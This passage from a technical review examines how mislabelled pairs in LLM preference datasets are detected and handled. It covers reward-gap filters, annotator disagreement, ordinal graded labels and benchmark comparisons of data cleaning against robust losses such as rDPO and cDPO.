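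As an outside check, the team had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by average gap into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4's label matched the original. The labels matched for 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% near zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. Most of the original labels in the lowest group therefore differ from GPT-4's, but that group is only about 3% of the validation set. Near a gap of zero, the labels matched little more often than chance, so reversing all the original labels there would gain nothing.

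Wang and colleagues next divided the training data into tenths by average gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone.

| Part of the training data, from lowest to highest gap | Accuracy on the validation set |
|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Clearly better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best of the tenths |

The result for the highest tenth suggests that keeping only the clearest pairs is risky. Training loss on these pairs quickly fell to zero while validation loss rose, and the team concluded that the model was learning surface patterns. Soft labels, the same smoothing as in cDPO, slowed the overfitting and improved accuracy considerably.

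Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths of the data made those pairs useful for training, and softening the labels in the lowest tenth also reduced the harm. Soft labels made almost no difference for pairs between 30% and 40% from the bottom. An adaptive margin, which requires a larger reward gap on pairs where the ten models gave a larger one, helped slightly in that range and also improved accuracy when the team applied it to the whole dataset.

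The team then compared several of these methods on the full training set and used the resulting reward models for reinforcement learning. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model to make differences between the reward models visible. With the ordinary reward model, or with the adaptive margin alone, the language model's distance from its starting point grew quickly and erratically late in training. It grew steadily with the three reward models trained with the suspect labels flipped or softened.

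GPT-4 judged the final models on 100 hostile prompts and 100 ordinary requests for help. All the new methods, including the margin alone, did much better than the ordinary reward model on hostile prompts but gained less on ordinary requests. One prompt came from a homeless user who wanted to live in a Walmart. The model tuned with the ordinary reward model replied only that it was an AI and could not provide information. The model tuned with soft labels and a margin advised against living in a store without permission and suggested local organizations that help homeless people. With 100 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points. Wang and colleagues call their evaluation incomplete and not very rigorous.

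### Whether correct labels could give the same results

The scoring models were trained on the same labels they were later used to check. Averaging the scores of ten models removes the effect of training order, but not the effect of any pattern the labels share. On the pair about studying for a test, the ten models' score gaps averaged −5.86, with a standard deviation of only 0.75. The models agree closely, but their scores are not independent because all ten learned from the same labels.

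Some of the results would appear even if every label were correct. In the earlier example, the longer response is better in 80% of pairs. Scoring models that learn only that longer is better give the other 20% negative gaps. A new model trained on those pairs alone learns that shorter is better and ranks only 20% of validation pairs correctly. Training it on the same pairs with the labels reversed raises its accuracy to 80%. Wang and colleagues also found that such pairs harmed training and that flipping their labels helped, but in this example none of the labels were wrong.

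GPT-4's labels are therefore the main evidence that the lowest group is mislabelled. GPT-4 did not learn from these ten models, but it may share some of their preferences. *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier findings that human preference labels and language-model judges both tend to favour long responses. If the scoring models learned this preference from the annotators, they and GPT-4 would both reject a correct label that favours a short answer.

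Among the models trained on the full training set, the ordinary reward model and the one with only a margin scored higher on the original validation labels than those trained on flipped or softened labels. But the models trained on flipped or softened labels did better overall and fluctuated less on GPT-4's labels and on the subset where GPT-4 and the annotators agreed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ordinary model had overfitted to noise.

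Random noise cannot produce this pattern. Randomly flipping validation labels shrinks the differences between models' scores, but the better model still scores higher, apart from chance variation that should be small with about 17,000 pairs. So either cleaning removed real signal, or the annotators' errors follow a pattern that the training and validation labels share. The second explanation is plausible because the crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links. But it holds only if GPT-4 is right where it disagrees with the annotators, and GPT-4 also judged the final models. People agreed with its verdicts on the models' responses 91% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (93%). Those comparisons may have been easier than the original pairs, on which researchers and crowdworkers agreed only 63% of the time.

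Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested the reward gap on labels from a language model, using human preferences as the check. They had the language model label Anthropic's dialogues and a set of Reddit summaries, then trained a reward model on those labels. The lower the reward gap, the less often the language model's label matched the human one, so the reward model could help locate mistakes in the labels it had learned from.

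They say a gap may be low because the reward model found no strong feature in either response, or because the label conflicts with features the model learned from the rest of the data. Their method reverses a label only if its gap is about as far below zero as the gaps of clearly good pairs are above it. It sends the next pairs in the ranking to human annotators, then retrains the reward model and repeats the process. They report matching the quality of full human annotation with people labelling only 6–7% of the pairs. The experiment uses the human labels as ground truth, so it shows that reward gaps can find labels that differ from them, but not whether the human labels are right.

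### Correct labels on difficult pairs

A correct label can conflict with what a model has learned because the model does not yet have the skill to judge the pair. Gao, Li and colleagues argue that many of the pairs that filters remove are of this kind. They split a dataset at random into two halves, trained a model with DPO on each half, and used each model to compute the DPO loss on the other half. They did this three times, which gave six models, and averaged each pair's loss over the three models that had not trained on it. These models could not have memorized the pair's label, whereas memorization can distort margins measured during training. A bias that runs through the whole dataset still affects the scores, because it is present in both halves.

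The team presented pairs to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in order of this loss, from easy to difficult. Performance improved at first, then declined when the models reached the difficult pairs. The easy pairs worked about as well in random order, so the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

To find out whether the difficult pairs were mislabelled, they flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of a small, carefully assembled dataset. Performance declined, and they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But if half of the labels in a group are wrong, half are still wrong after flipping, so the result rules out only a group in which the great majority are wrong. Wang and colleagues improved results by flipping the lowest-ranked 10–20% of a noisier dataset, and their figures suggest that such groups exist only at the far end of the ranking.

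Better evidence comes from three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The best results came from using 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, about 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model. Whether a label is correct does not depend on the size of the model, so this suggests that at least some of the extra pairs were correct but too hard for the smaller models. However, the experiment cannot rule out that larger models tolerate wrong labels better.

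Examples from the dataset support both explanations. In a pair about 60% of the way up the difficulty ranking, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct, and the rejected one is too small by a factor of about ten. In one of the three hardest pairs, the task is to add punctuation to the title of a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one adds a long description of the Alaskan coast, so the label is probably wrong. A filter that keeps the easiest half of the data discards both pairs.

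Losing correct pairs can hurt a model's other skills. When the team trained Mistral-7B on the easier half of UltraFeedback, the model scored 14.5% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 30.4% after DPO on all the data. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. Part of the drop came from correct answers in the wrong format. The other three models also scored lower than with plain DPO, but only by 0.8 to 6 points. Mistral-7B's drop did not show up on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, where its length-adjusted win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%.

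### Disagreement without error

Agreement among annotators does not depend on a trained model, but annotators can disagree for different reasons. *Diverging Preferences* examines why they disagreed in MultiPref and in Nvidia's HelpSteer2, where 24% of pairs had diverging preferences. The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each, and could assign more than one cause to a pair.

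| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
| Refusing against complying | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one typical case, the user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A labeler could reasonably prefer either the 356-word response, which goes through a list of considerations, or the 53-word response, which says that it depends on personal preference.

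If these figures are representative, a filter that drops disputed pairs mostly removes differences of taste. Even the last row covers cases where a response contains an error that some people missed or thought less important, rather than cases of careless annotation. The study probably understates carelessness, because its list of causes has no entry for an annotator who misread the prompt, and a researcher can always attribute a disagreement to length when the two responses differ in length. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa just under 0.6), and the analysis left out pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

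A reward gap does not identify these disputes. The researchers tested how often a pair with strongly diverging preferences had a smaller gap than a pair on which people agreed. Guessing would give 50%, and ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A filter that drops pairs with small reward gaps therefore keeps most of the disputed pairs that an agreement filter would remove. A language-model judge also failed to separate the two groups on MultiPref, where it named a winner for 73.8% of disputed pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

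Filters that reject labels with negative gaps can also erase minority preferences. Suppose that 70 of 100 people prefer the longer of two answers, 30 prefer the shorter, and nobody makes a mistake. A well-fitted reward model scores the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The 30 labels for the shorter answer then have a gap of −0.85. Dropping them makes the remaining labels unanimous, and flipping them records 30 people as preferring the answer they rejected.

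Judges that check labels favour certain kinds of response in such cases. On disputed pairs where one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the language-model judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. On ambiguous requests, it scored responses that covered several interpretations 8.5 out of 10 on average, and responses that asked for clarification 6.9. A developer who uses such a judge to correct labels will tend to reverse those of annotators who favour refusals or clarifying questions.

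### The dispute over near-equal pairs

Misjudging a low-margin pair does the least harm, and filters remove more of these pairs than any others. One argument for keeping them is that a good model has little left to learn from obvious comparisons. In many datasets both responses come from the same model, so most pairs differ only slightly, as Wang and colleagues note. If developers drop these pairs, the model may never learn to choose between two competent answers. Some pairs also have near-equal average scores because strong preferences cancel out, as when half of users want a short answer and half want a detailed one.

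A single label saying which response is better carries almost no information when people are closely divided. If people would split 55 to 45 over a pair, one label provides about a hundredth as much information about which response is more popular as it does when they would split 95 to 5. A majority vote would need about 270 people to pick the 55% side with 95% reliability. The label is also the same whether the annotator barely noticed a difference or felt strongly about it, and plain DPO keeps increasing the margin between the two responses in both cases.

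Many weak labels can together teach a model a preference if the pairs share a pattern. The second-lowest fifth of Anthropic's training data contains about 30,000 pairs, easily enough to reveal a consistent 55% preference, yet reward models trained on either half of it performed no better than chance on the full validation set. This suggests that the labels had no common pattern that helped with the data as a whole. It doesn't rule out that they helped with fine distinctions, because accuracy on that set mostly reflects easier pairs. The ten models had also selected these pairs because they found little difference between the responses.

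The argument for dropping near-equal pairs is therefore strongest when each pair has only one yes-or-no label and the developer cannot collect more. The argument about minority views is not much help there, because one label does not show whether other people would disagree.

### Graded labels as an alternative

If annotators record how strong each preference is, developers can keep the weak ones without treating them as full preferences. Developers have used such grades in several ad hoc ways. Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a margin from the reward gap, with a fixed value for each grade, from 3 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better". Others multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the grade, or turned the grades into target probabilities such as 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

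Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that somebody has to choose these numbers by hand. They use ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Let s be the reward gap in favour of response a. A series of thresholds divides the possible values of s into ranges, one for each grade. The probability of a grade between the thresholds ζ₁ and ζ₂ is

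σ(ζ₂ − s) − σ(ζ₁ − s),

and training minimizes the negative log of the probability of the recorded grade. It fits the thresholds together with the reward model.

Under this loss, a grade with a threshold on each side is most probable when the reward gap s is halfway between them. If the thresholds are at −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3, the label "about equal" moves the gap towards 0, "slightly better" towards 1, and "better" towards 2.25. Only "significantly better" keeps increasing the gap without limit. cDPO also stops the margin at a finite value, but that value is the same for every pair, whereas here it depends on the annotator's grade. Near-equal pairs, which a filter would have discarded, become evidence that the two responses deserve similar scores.

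The team trained reward models from three base models on HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which have seven grades, and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds averaged roughly 2 to 5 points higher on RewardBench than each of the three improvised methods. But it beat the best of those methods in only seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, and on HelpSteer2 with Zephyr-7B it trailed by almost 4 points on RewardBench. None of these comparisons included a filter that drops the weak grades, so they do not show whether using near-equal pairs is better than discarding them.

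On 448 held-out pairs, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. The improvised models, with thresholds fitted after training, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. On RewardBench, the graded model made 282 ranking errors, while an ordinary reward model made 433. The average reward gap on errors also fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Some of this drop may come from a smaller overall scale of rewards, which the method's regularization encourages.

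Afsharrad and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong grades. Moving every grade by one level barely changed the results, because the thresholds can move as well. Replacing 25% of grades at random did no visible harm, and the model still learned something useful at 50%. But these replacements reverse only about 11% and 21% of preferences, because just three of the seven grades favour the opposite response. Plain DPO also loses relatively little at those reversal rates in Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiments.

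A grade from one annotator doesn't show whether others would disagree. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. Any one of those annotators alone would have given the pair a strong grade in one direction, and averaging everyone's grades could make it look like a tie.

Some reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that assigns a probability to each possible rating. The model in *Diverging Preferences* predicts an average and a variance, and learns from every annotator's label. It matched ordinary reward models at picking the preferred response and was better at identifying pairs that annotators disagreed on. It ranked a disputed pair as more divisive than an agreed one 61.5% of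 the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, which is above chance but too unreliable for deciding which individual pairs to keep. Training such a model also requires labels from several annotators per pair.

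## Comparisons of cleaning methods and robust losses on unaltered datasets

Finding doubtful pairs is useful only if removing or relabelling them produces a better model. Yeh and Li (2025) ran the broadest test of this in *Clean First, Align Later*, with a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets without adding any errors. They then trained Meta's Llama3-8B on each cleaned version, first to imitate the chosen responses (supervised fine-tuning) and then with DPO, and compared each resulting model with one trained in the same two stages on the uncleaned data.

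Two of the datasets, Anthropic's dialogues (160,800 training pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), contain many requests for harmful content. The others are UltraFeedback (54,825), which GPT-4 labelled, and HelpSteer2 (8,677), which human annotators labelled.

The most successful method used a committee of six public reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard. Under the majority rule, a pair is suspect if at least four of the six models score the rejected response higher than the chosen one. A stricter rule requires all six to do so.

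Other methods used GPT-4o to score the two responses, or used the average reward gap of models trained on the dataset itself, as Wang and colleagues did. Still others used the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard it is for a language model to predict, or used only the prompts. The committee was fairly cheap to run. Scoring all of Anthropic's dialogues took under six hours on four Nvidia H200 processors, while the GPT-4o scores cost about $350.

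### Removing pairs or flipping their labels

The table shows the average reward of the trained models' responses, according to a gold reward model that was not on the committee. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences within a row are meaningful.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Majority vote, pairs removed | Majority vote, labels flipped | Unanimous vote, pairs removed | Most complex prompts kept |
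|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 6.001 | 7.287 | 7.010 | 6.278 | 6.720 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.253 | 4.028 | 4.050 | 4.001 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 8.478 | 3.179 | 3.273 | 7.034 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.834 | 5.458 | 5.211 | 6.518 |

Removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the highest score of all 13 methods on every dataset. Yeh and Li tried both removing suspect pairs and flipping their labels, with five ways of finding those pairs on each of the four datasets. Removal scored higher than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It scored higher than leaving the data uncleaned in 13 of the 20 cases, while flipping did so in only three.

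If wrong labels were the only problem and every pair influenced the model equally, removing the suspect pairs would never be the best option. Flipping all their labels would be better if more than half were wrong, and leaving them alone would be better if fewer than half were. Yet with majority voting, removal came first on all four datasets. This suggests that the suspect pairs do harm whichever way they are labeled, or that the gains have little to do with labels.

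Yeh and Li found some evidence for the first possibility when they read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee's majority had voted against and 50 that it had not. Many of the suspect pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions without any product data, so the committee was partly filtering out bad prompts. The responses were generic or made up, so reversing the label could not help, and some of the labels were already right.

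Anthropic's dialogues are the exception, since flipping also did much better than no cleaning there. By the same reasoning, most of the suspect labels in that dataset were probably wrong, at least by the gold model's standard. Wang and colleagues also had some success flipping the lowest-ranked pairs in the same data.

### One judge or several

Majority voting also beat removal based on GPT-4o's scores on all four datasets, and Yeh and Li conclude that several judges are better than one. They suggest that the difference comes from pairs in which both responses are harmful. In their explanation, a single judge has to prefer one response and so keeps about half of these pairs, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove them. But if six models vote at random, at least four of them vote against the label only 34% of the time, so a committee using the majority rule would remove fewer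 of these pairs than the single judge.

The unanimous rule uses the same six judges but did worse than GPT-4o on three of the four datasets, so the number of judges can't be the whole explanation. The judges are also specialized models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and Yeh and Li did not test any of them alone.

### Gains without checking any labels

One of the methods ignores the responses and labels. It tags each prompt by topic and task and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, on the theory that these are the most complex. With one pair per prompt, the subset is less than 4% of Anthropic's dialogues, but the average reward still rose from 6.001 to 6.720. The reward also rose clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF, barely changed on HelpSteer2 and fell on UltraFeedback. Choosing prompts for the diversity of their tags gave similar results.

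A better average reward after cleaning therefore doesn't prove that the original labels were wrong, since the prompts may have improved or the model may have benefited from shorter training. Each model made one pass through its data in batches of 64, so DPO took about 2,500 steps on all of Anthropic's dialogues but only about 94 on 6,000 pairs. Stopping early can itself protect against wrong labels, as Im and Li's theorem suggests.

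The evaluations of the 13 methods all lack a control that removes the same number of pairs at random, but other results provide some of the missing evidence. Flipping leaves the number of pairs unchanged, so shorter training can't explain its gain of 1.0 on Anthropic's dialogues. On the same dataset, removing up to 40% of the pairs by reward gap raised the score by at most 0.33, while the committee's majority voting raised it by 1.29. A smaller dataset alone is therefore unlikely to explain the committee's gain there. This explanation is harder to rule out on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, where the committee's gains were 0.14 and 0.33.

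Cleaning also changed the supervised fine-tuning stage, which used the chosen responses from the cleaned data. If the committee ranks the rejected response in a pair higher, removing the pair keeps the model from being fine-tuned on the lower-ranked response, while flipping the label fine-tunes it on the higher-ranked one instead. Either change could raise the reward even if the cleaner labels did not help DPO. Separating the two effects would require starting DPO from the same fine-tuned model in every run.

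### Two measures that disagree

Yeh and Li also report a win-tie rate, which is the share of 200 test prompts on which GPT-4o scored the model trained on cleaned data at least as high as the other model. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each have a win-tie rate of 0.65 rather than 0.5. With this sample size, a rate near 0.65 has a margin of error of almost seven percentage points.

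Of the 52 combinations of method and dataset, 45 had a win-tie rate above 0.5, but only 22 had a higher average reward than no cleaning. On UltraFeedback, all 13 methods had win-tie rates between 0.58 and 0.69, but the average reward fell for ten of them. If about a quarter of the comparisons were ties, equal numbers of wins and losses would give a win-tie rate of about 0.63, near the middle of that range.

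The best share of data to remove also depends on the measure. Yeh and Li tested a reward-gap filter and a perplexity filter, removing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of each dataset, and concluded that removing 20–30% worked best. By win-tie rate, the best share was 20% or 30% in five of the eight cases. By average reward, it was in that range in only three, and 10% was best in four. The main results for these two filters use whichever share performed best, which gives them an advantage over methods with a single setting. Majority voting has no such setting, so this selection does not explain its lead.

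The scores also moved erratically between settings. On Anthropic's dialogues, the reward-gap filter scored 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06 as the share rose from 10% to 40%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous filter cut the score from 6.3 to 3.3, while the majority filter raised it to 8.5. This is stranger, because the majority filter removes every pair that the unanimous filter does, plus those that only four or five of the six models vote against. Perhaps those additional pairs were extremely harmful, or perhaps small changes in the data can make this model answer dangerous requests differently. Repeated training runs would help distinguish these explanations, but the results have no error bars.

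Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other gold reward models. Majority voting improved the scores from both on Anthropic's dialogues, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, one of them scored the uncleaned model above all 13 cleaned ones. These checks reduce the risk that the result depends on one scoring model, but the committee and the gold models are all public reward models and may favor the same kinds of responses. If so, a model trained on data the committee has cleaned will produce responses that the gold models score highly, whether or not people would prefer them.

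### Other losses and other base models

Yeh and Li also tested the majority filter with seven losses besides DPO, including IPO, SLiC and rDPO. Across all eight losses, cleaning raised the average reward in 30 of the 32 combinations of loss and dataset. The larger of the two drops was with CPO on HelpSteer2, where the average reward fell from 6.920 to 4.305. The same model had a win-tie rate of 0.705, which on its own would have suggested that cleaning helped. The other drop, from 3.826 to 3.369, was on PKU-SafeRLHF with KTO, a loss that does not need paired responses.

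The filter's record with four other base models, all trained with DPO, depends on the dataset.

| Base model | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.09 | +0.11 | +2.65 | −0.16 |
| Mistral-7B | +1.42 | −0.05 | +1.43 | 0.00 |
| phi-2 | +0.66 | −0.07 | +1.63 | −0.31 |
| Llama3.2-1B | +1.42 | +0.05 | +2.71 | −0.12 |

The gains on Anthropic's dialogues and PKU-SafeRLHF are large and consistent. The effect on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 is close to zero or slightly negative, so the small gains with Llama3-8B may have been due to chance.

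Cleaner original labels could explain the difference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2's predecessor as having minimal noise of their own. That fits the UltraFeedback result but not the large gains on PKU-SafeRLHF. For PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the description concerns ratings of harm severity, not preferences between responses. Annotators and reward models might agree about severity and still weigh helpfulness against safety differently. In that case, filtering would replace the dataset's preferences with the committee's, and evaluation with a gold model whose preferences resemble the committee's would show a large improvement.

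### rDPO and cDPO on natural noise

The direct evidence for rDPO on natural noise comes from Anthropic's dialogues. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how often each tuned model's response beat the dataset's chosen response, and reported the percentage improvement over the starting model.

| Base model | Judge | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Llama-2-13b-chat | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
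| Llama-2-7b | GPT-4 | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

These appear to be relative improvements, so the actual win rates of rDPO and DPO probably differ by less than 5.4 points. The team also tuned rDPO more carefully than its competitors. They tried flip rates of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 with rDPO, picked 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on part of the test set, and used the same value for cDPO without a separate search. A flip rate of 0.1 is well below the 25–37% implied by the agreement figures for this dataset, so it probably corrects for only part of the noise.

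PrefCleanBench suggests the opposite. Without cleaning, the model trained with rDPO scored lower than the one trained with DPO on all four datasets. The largest gap was on Anthropic's dialogues, where rDPO scored 4.240 and DPO scored 6.001, although rDPO should have the most label noise to correct there.

Yeh and Li designed the benchmark to compare cleaning methods, not losses. Their published settings include one learning rate and one β for preference training, but no assumed flip rate for rDPO. All seven alternative losses scored below DPO on Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, perhaps because the shared settings suit DPO better. At the same β, rDPO also moves the model further from its reference than DPO does, so it might need a larger β to do well. If the assumed flip rate was zero, the default in Hugging Face's TRL library, rDPO and DPO were identical and the gap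 between their scores reflects only variation between runs.

A comparison designed to rank losses gives a less lopsided result. Cho and colleagues trained three models for one pass on unaltered UltraFeedback and used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, to compare their responses with those of a DPO-trained model. The table shows win rates averaged over seven sets of test prompts, where 50 means performance equal to DPO.

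| Loss | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.5 |
| rDPO | 50.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.8 | 51.1 | 47.4 |
| RE-PO | 53.4 | 51.3 | 44.0 |
| ROPO | 51.3 | 60.0 | 59.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 54.2 | 59.4 | 63.3 |

cDPO did worse than DPO with every model, as it did in Chowdhury and colleagues' test. rDPO was close to DPO or slightly below it. PLC-DPO, the team's own method, and ROPO were clearly ahead with the two larger models.

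The size of the lead over DPO depends on the judge. On the 80 Vicuna prompts, Skywork-Reward-V2 gave Qwen2.5-7B win rates against DPO of 76.9% with PLC-DPO and 71.9% with ROPO. When Cho and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the win rates were 61.3% and 55.0%. Both judges favored the two methods over DPO, but a 55% win rate on 80 prompts could easily be due to chance.

The ranking also changes with the dataset. Cho and colleagues added three more datasets, for a total of 57 combinations of dataset, model and test set. Across all 57, rDPO had the second-highest average, 55.5%, while ROPO averaged 46.7%, with a worst result of 12.7%. On the 21 UltraFeedback combinations, ROPO had averaged 59.6% and rDPO no more than 50.2%, so on the other 36, ROPO must have averaged about 39% and rDPO at least 58%. A developer who tested only on UltraFeedback would have picked ROPO over rDPO and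 might have got worse results on other data.

### Why a correction for flips may not suit real data

Simulations with known true preferences help explain these mixed results. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) fitted a linear preference model to labels with different kinds of flips. They measured error as the distance between the fitted and true parameters, relative to the size of the true ones. With random flips at rates from 10% to 40%, rDPO cut the average error from 0.632 to 0.406. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, rDPO cut the error only from 0.666 to 0.556, less than half the relative improvement.

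rDPO mainly restored the strength of preferences that the flips had weakened, as the theory for uniform flips predicts. Almost none of the gain came from learning a better direction. The angle between the fitted and true preferences was the same for rDPO and DPO under random flips (0.383), and nearly the same under feature-dependent flips (0.592 and 0.591). If annotators favour long answers, for example, rDPO can strengthen the model's preferences without reducing its length bias.

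With no flips, DPO's error was 0.162, while rDPO's was 0.445 because its assumed flip rate was still positive. This could explain why rDPO gains little on UltraFeedback, if that dataset's labels are fairly clean. The noisy-likelihood loss had a smaller error than rDPO in all three conditions (0.385 with random flips, 0.530 with feature-dependent flips and 0.311 with none).

Luo and colleagues propose a variant of that loss, RW-DPO, which gives each pair a reliability weight. The weight stays at 1 if the model's preference matches the label or contradicts it only mildly, and falls towards 0 as the contradiction grows. On clean simulated labels, RW-DPO's error was 0.178, close to DPO's. The team then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. RW-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 52.8% and PLC-DPO's was 53.8%, over three runs that differed by only about half a point.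 The PLC-DPO result supports Cho and colleagues' finding that the method helps on this dataset, though the gain is small and the judge was again Skywork-Reward-V2.

Some bad pairs do not fit any model of flipped labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PORT* that a preferred response can contain a factual error and a rejected one can contain sound reasoning. Label smoothing, pair weights and filters treat each response as a unit, so they can't keep the good part and discard the rest. PORT instead weights individual tokens, using the probabilities that the model assigns to them. Like methods that weight whole pairs by the model's own margins, it can reinforce the model's existing errors.

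### Using a filter and a robust loss together

A filter and a robust loss could complement each other, with the filter removing the worst pairs and the loss tolerating the errors that remain. They could also be redundant if both deal with the same errors. Finding out requires training four models, one with neither method, one with only the filter, one with only the robust loss and one with both. PrefCleanBench includes such a comparison for majority voting and rDPO, although Yeh and Li do not present it that way.

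| Dataset | DPO | rDPO | Filter with DPO | Filter with rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 6.001 | 4.240 | 7.287 | 5.390 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.656 | 4.253 | 3.789 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 4.900 | 8.478 | 6.036 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.811 | 6.834 | 6.155 |

The filter with plain DPO was the best combination on every dataset. The filter also improved rDPO every time, but not enough to match DPO on the uncleaned data. If rDPO had already corrected for the wrong labels, filtering should have helped it much less than it helped DPO. That happened only on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the gain was 1.14 with rDPO and 2.16 with DPO. On the other three datasets, the gains were about the same with either loss. Either rDPO did not correct for the errors that the filter removed, or the filter helped for reasons unrelated to labels. Because the settings may have put rDPO at a disadvantage,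 these results are weak evidence against combining a filter with a well-tuned robust loss.

Yeh and Li suggest that rDPO benefits more from complex prompts than from majority voting because it can already handle noisy labels. Complex prompts have the higher win-tie rate on three of the four datasets, but each method has the higher average reward on two.

A developer who filters the data before training with rDPO should also lower the loss's assumed flip rate. If 25 of 100 labels are wrong and a filter removes 25 pairs, 15 of them mislabelled, the remaining flip rate is 10 in 75, or about 0.13. With the assumed rate still at 0.25, rDPO would fit a true preference probability of 0.80 as 0.94. The correct rate is hard to set because the developer has to estimate how many wrong labels the filter missed. Those errors are also unlikely to be random, since they are the ones that the scoring models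 scored as plausible.

ROPO, which has a built-in filter, avoids this problem because it needs no flip rate. In their main comparison, Cho and colleagues tested ROPO only as a complete method, so their results do not separate the effects of its parts. Liang and colleagues tested the parts separately, but they did not test the filter with plain DPO, the combination that did best in PrefCleanBench.

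## Comparisons of small curated sets with larger noisy ones

Removing doubtful pairs lowers the share of wrong labels but leaves fewer pairs to train on. In theory, if labels are flipped uniformly at random, n pairs with flip rate ε carry about as much information as n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs with 30% of its labels wrong is then equivalent to about 16,000 clean pairs. If a filter removes 40,000 pairs, 24,000 of them mislabelled, the remaining 60,000 have a flip rate of 10% and are equivalent to about 38,000 clean pairs, 2.4 times as many as the whole dataset.

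### How good a filter has to be

A smaller set of n′ pairs with flip rate ε′ matches the original when

n′(1 − 2ε′)² = n(1 − 2ε)².

Keeping a random 60% of the pairs leaves the flip rate unchanged and loses 40% of the information. In the example, a filter that keeps 60% has to lower the flip rate from 0.30 to 0.24 to retain as much information as the full dataset. The next table gives the highest flip rate at which a subset still matches the full dataset. The starting rates come from the agreement figures for OpenAI's labelers (0.16 to 0.27) and from the upper estimate for Anthropic's dialogues (0.37).

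| Flip rate of the full dataset | Keep 80% | Keep 60% | Keep 40% | Keep 20% | Keep 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.06 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.14 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.21 | impossible |

"Impossible" means that even a perfectly clean subset would be too small. For 5% of the pairs to match the full set, the original flip rate would have to be at least 0.39. These figures assume that an upper bound on the error is exact and that label errors are random. The label errors left after real filtering are unlikely to be random, so they may do more harm than the formula predicts.

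The same arithmetic can be used to decide what to do with the pairs that a filter rejects. In the example, 60% of the 40,000 rejected labels are wrong. Flipping them all would give 100,000 pairs with a flip rate of 22%, equivalent to about 31,000 clean pairs. This is better than leaving the labels alone (16,000) but worse than removing the pairs (38,000).

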